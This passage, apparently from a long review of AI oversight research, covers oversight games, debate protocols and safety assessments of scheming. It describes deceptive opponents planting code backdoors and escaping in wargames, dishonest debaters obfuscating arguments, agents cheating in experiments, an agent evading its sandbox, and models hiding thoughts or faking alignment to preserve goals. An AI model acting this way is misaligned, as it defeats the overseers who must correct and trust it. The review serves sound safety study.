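The success rates come from the fitted curves and allow for oversight in several stages. Debate's rate of 51.7% is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, though it is much higher than the rates for the other games. In Wargames, the overseer gained more from general ability but still had the lowest success rate, because the opponent started with a large advantage.

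These numbers are a poor guide to the risk from a real system. The opponents were prompted to deceive, and in Wargames a third model determined what happened and whether the AI had escaped. The models, such as GPT-4o, are also old. The trends are more useful than the percentages because they show that the balance between the two sides can shift as models improve. In Backdoor Code, overseers had the advantage among weaker models, but the opponents' fitted line was steeper and crossed the overseers' line. A developer who had tested only weaker models would have seen the overseers winning.

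Extending the trend lines is also risky. Stronger models produced working backdoors more often but were no better at disguising them. Their advantage might therefore stop growing once nearly all their backdoors worked, and a straight line would then overstate the danger.

### Supervising a stronger model in small steps

A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next, so developers may not need a model to oversee a much stronger one directly. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and calculate how many steps give the best chance of success.

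Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's skill. If the opponent is 400 points more capable, the advantage disappears, and direct oversight works 50% of the time. If the overseer instead supervises a model halfway between them in ability, and that model supervises the opponent, each has a 200-point advantage and succeeds 76% of the time. Both must succeed, so the overall chance is 58%. With three steps of oversight, each succeeds 82% of the time, but the overall chance falls to 56%.

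Without that initial advantage, extra steps lower the chance of success. Direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time. Each of two smaller steps succeeds 24% of the time, so the chance that both succeed is 6%.

The calculation assumes that winning one game makes the defeated opponent trustworthy enough to oversee the next, and the predictions for the four games assume that skill never levels off. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could compound or reduce errors. For example, if the first overseer has a blind spot, the model it trains might inherit the blind spot and pass it on.

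Small risks add up over successive generations of models, even if the failures are independent. If oversight fails 10% of the time with each new generation, the chance of getting through seven generations without a failure is 48%. Engels and colleagues compare this with standards in other industries, such as the limit for American nuclear reactors of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation. Oversight does not come close to that reliability in any of their games.

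### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

A protocol can also fail on hard questions for a reason that never comes up on easy ones. Debates about complicated work depend on narrowing the disagreement to something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value, then that one step in the function is wrong, then that the step relies on a different version of a software library from the one in use. The judge only has to check the version and doesn't need to understand the whole program.

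Debate works if the honest debater can find the flaw in the other side's argument. In the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into smaller claims so difficult that neither side can tell which one is wrong. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, divides the possible divisors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a divisor. The honest debater can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But finding a divisor can take far longer than running that test, and the honest debater has to choose one range to challenge. If only one range contains a divisor, a random choice will be wrong nine times out of ten. A judge who looks only at the challenged claim will then side with the dishonest debater.

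If the number were small, the honest debater could try every divisor and would always find the false claim. The protocol would therefore look reliable in tests on small numbers but fail on large ones.

Obfuscated arguments arose in Barnes's own experiments without anyone planning them. Many later debate experiments were unlikely to reveal the problem, because one quotation from a hidden story often settled the question. Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, has written that scalable oversight experiments since Barnes's work lacked the power to detect obfuscated arguments. He hopes for more experiments with people and for datasets built to provoke the problem.

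Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by changing who has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the prime number example, the estimator would give the probability that each range contains no divisors. A prover that hasn't located the divisor can't reliably show that any of these estimates is wrong.

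An estimator could also defeat a good argument by making every probability slightly too low. If an argument needs 100 independent claims to be true, and the estimator gives each a 99% chance, the chance that they are all true is only 37%. The honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in these probabilities. For a computer program, that might mean providing many tests, so the case for the program remains strong even if some are doubtful.

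Under the paper's assumptions, an honest prover with a stable argument can always win. An honest estimator can win on average against a false argument, stable or not, using about as much computation as the prover. The protocol's weakness is that it rejects true answers supported only by unstable arguments. This is safer than accepting false answers, but it could make the method useless for some important questions.

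Theory of this kind relies on several specific assumptions instead of a vague one that nothing will change. The prover must be able to find a stable argument, people must judge the smallest claims correctly, and training must produce debaters that play the game well. Researchers can at least look for cases where these assumptions fail. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

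### Judging whether a whole system is safe

A debate settles one question at a time, but a developer has to decide whether a whole system is safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which people and AI agents research how to align the next generation of agents. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, and argue that the assessment could still be convincing and badly wrong.

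The first difficulty is measurement, because nobody can safely give a very capable system the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on model organisms, and someone must then judge how far the results apply to the real system. That judgment is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. It has no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors in it.

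Other sciences face the same problem but can usually recover from their mistakes. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on such corrections, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

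Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more work than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may be impossible for people to follow.

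The April 2026 experiment with AI agents offers some support, because the agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. But the researchers caught them, and Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if developers train agents only to get good results. Bowkis and colleagues make a plausible case that undetected errors will become a serious problem, but they don't measure how common such errors are now.

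### Ten studies that share an assumption

Combining sound studies can also produce a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a system is not scheming. Together they seem to make scheming very unlikely, but the papers may all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten could be invalid.

The effect can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is scheming. Each study has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the system is not scheming and a 40% chance if it is. One reassuring result therefore doubles the odds that the system is not scheming. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results multiply those odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

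Now suppose that all ten studies assume that the system can't tell it is being tested, and that there is a 10% chance that this is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming system behaves well in the tests, and each study has an 80% chance of a reassuring result either way. Ten reassuring results are then much less impressive:

| | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|
| Before any studies | 50% |
| Ten reassuring studies, treated as independent | 0.1% |
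| The same ten studies, with a 10% chance that their shared assumption is wrong | 9.2% |
| A hundred such studies | 9.1% |
| The original ten plus one that does not need the assumption | 4.8% |

The developer who treats the studies as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 90. Adding another 90 studies of the same kind barely reduces the risk, while adding a single study that avoids the assumption cuts it almost in half.

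In practice, nobody has a list of the shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that studies may share more than their methods, since the agents that produce them share training data and their human reviewers share biases. Comparing studies two at a time may not reveal the connection. For example, if someone flips two fair coins and records whether they match, any two of the three results are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

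Much of the evidence on alignment methods overlaps in this way. Engels and colleagues' games, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' scores for oversight protocols and many debate experiments all rely on models that lie because someone told them to. If models that lie for their own reasons behave differently, all these results would be less informative. Agreement among them is therefore weaker support than agreement among the same number of independent studies.

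Existing protocols do not solve this problem. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every part is true. In a safety assessment, however, the parts are probabilities that depend on each other. Some parts are also hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to the system a developer wants to release.

### Tasks for practising these judgments

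Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to test such judgments with known answers. Most use either tasks that only experts can grade or research that people completed after a model's training data ended.

- **Continuing a finished project.** An agent receives the notes, code and meeting records from part of a completed research project. Experimenters compare how it continues with what human researchers do.
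- **Forecasting related events.** This tests whether a model can combine evidence that isn't independent. For example, a candidate might have a 50% chance of winning each of two neighbouring states. The chance of winning both is 25% if the results are independent, but much higher if the same swing in opinion affects both.
- **Reproducing known results.** Teams of non-experts and agents try to solve research problems that other people have already solved, under different ways of organising and reviewing the work.
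- **Choosing what to train on.** Experimenters train models on easier tasks and check which ones improve performance on completed research. Older models are useful here because more research has appeared since their training ended.
- **Condensing a body of research.** An agent replaces a large collection of papers with a few new studies that people can check. The score is how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone.
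- **Hiding errors.** One team has an agent plant mistakes in a collection of papers, and another team uses agents to look for them.

These tasks are closer to the judgments behind a safety assessment than chemistry questions or chess puzzles are. Forecasting is especially useful because a model that ignores correlations will make measurable mistakes. But people already understand many of the correlations between election results, and the dangerous correlations in alignment research may be ones nobody has thought of. Planted errors have a similar limitation, since an agent told to hide a mistake may choose a different kind from those that training would produce.

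### Has anyone met the hard version of the problem?

Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. Geoffrey Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it at a conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky began by saying that today's institutions, or any much like them, are probably not capable of aligning superhuman systems, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). Yudkowsky had already helped to write a bleaker statement of this view, *The Problem* (2025), in which Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues say they expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods or understanding. Irving, a co-author of both the prover-estimator proposal and the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, does not think existing methods are adequate either.

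Evan Hubinger of Anthropic takes a position between these two. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers most current models pretty well aligned but says researchers have met only the easy versions of the problem. People could still find out what a model had done by reading the record of its work. The misaligned models researchers had found were also easy to detect, because those models wrote down their bad reasoning or behaved badly in invented scenarios. Jan Leike, who worked on the April study with Wen, similarly told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers are still working "on easy mode".

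Hubinger gives two reasons to expect a change. The first is that a model may become better at imitating a superintelligent AI. A weak model does this poorly, so training that rewards good work favours other characters. As the imitation improves, training could start to favour a character based on the model's guess about how a real superintelligence would behave, and that character might be much better at hiding bad intentions. Hubinger worries more about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Gaining money and influence helps with almost any such task, and a system with long-term goals has a reason to fake good behaviour so that training doesn't change those goals. In early 2024, Hubinger gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and in 2025 still considered it the most worrying possibility.

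If either prediction is right, success on today's models would be a poor guide to success on more capable ones, because something important changes with ability. So far, nobody has clearly observed the mechanisms behind either prediction. Even when OpenAI's agent evaded its sandbox, people could see what it had done wrong from the records it left, though it worked on far longer tasks than earlier models.

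Despite these doubts, Hubinger wants more tests on model organisms, which are models with planted flaws. Developers may have to choose a training method for a very capable system without being able to check the result. Hubinger suspects that the strongest evidence for such a method will come from trying it on model organisms. One comment on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* rejects this kind of inference, arguing that nobody can verify a clever method by testing it on AIs too weak to be dangerous if it fails. In the experiments with censored models, only some of the techniques that had worked on planted secrets also worked, which partly supports each position.

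Hubinger also hopes that researchers can keep checking models by reading their internal activity. A more capable model can behave better during a test, but it isn't clear that it can also avoid thinking about the test. Another commenter replies that there are early signs of models learning to control their own thoughts, and that training against what this monitoring detects would encourage models to hide it.

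### Do small improvements keep the problem small?

Another person replying to Hubinger thinks alignment is much easier than expected, because developers can fail many times and learn from each mistake. On this view, AI progress is smooth, so each new model is only slightly more capable than the last and none becomes powerful enough to make a failure permanent. Hubinger answers that smooth progress can still be exponential, in which case the gap between one model and the next keeps growing.

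Whether the gap grows depends on how people measure it. Another reply suggests using Elo ratings, on which the leading models had been rising by a roughly steady amount each year. If each generation gained 100 points, people would prefer its answers to the previous generation's about 64% of the time.

Engels and colleagues' results show why keeping the gap in ability between overseer and model steady would not guarantee that oversight keeps working. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so overseeing a model 100 points stronger should get easier as both improve, but in Backdoor Code it should get harder. The hope of advancing in small steps therefore depends on whether real oversight resembles Backdoor Code or the other three games, and on whether people can recover from the first serious failure. The games provide a little evidence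 about which games real oversight resembles, but none about whether people could recover.

### Can AI systems finish the work?

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help only for the next few generations of models, according to the summary of *Paul Christiano*, a November 2026 interview by Patel (2026). Christiano thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they become more capable. If development does not slow down, Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

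Using several methods together could improve the odds, but only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Three independent methods with a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance that at least one works. If all three work when a shared assumption is true and fail when it is false, the chance stays at 40%.

Hubinger agrees that handing alignment research to AI systems is a very good plan but thinks people must keep working on the hard parts themselves. Otherwise they won't know what to ask the systems for or how to judge the results. In his view, people may also have to solve some of the hard problems before they can get systems they trust with the research. Bowkis and colleagues go further and argue that the research could go wrong even if the systems are trying to help.

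Wen and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, where a computer can score each attempt. They argue that solving this problem "in a general way" would let developers move on to problems where nobody can score the result. People would act as the weak supervisors, and the method would get better work out of the model than their judgments alone could.

The evidence so far does not show that anyone has found such a general method. The agents' methods did not carry over reliably to other tasks, and the one tried in Anthropic's production training made no clear difference. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on, and work elsewhere only if those features are present. If the features are missing on a task with an answer key, researchers see the score drop within hours, but they would have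 no score to check on alignment research that nobody can grade.
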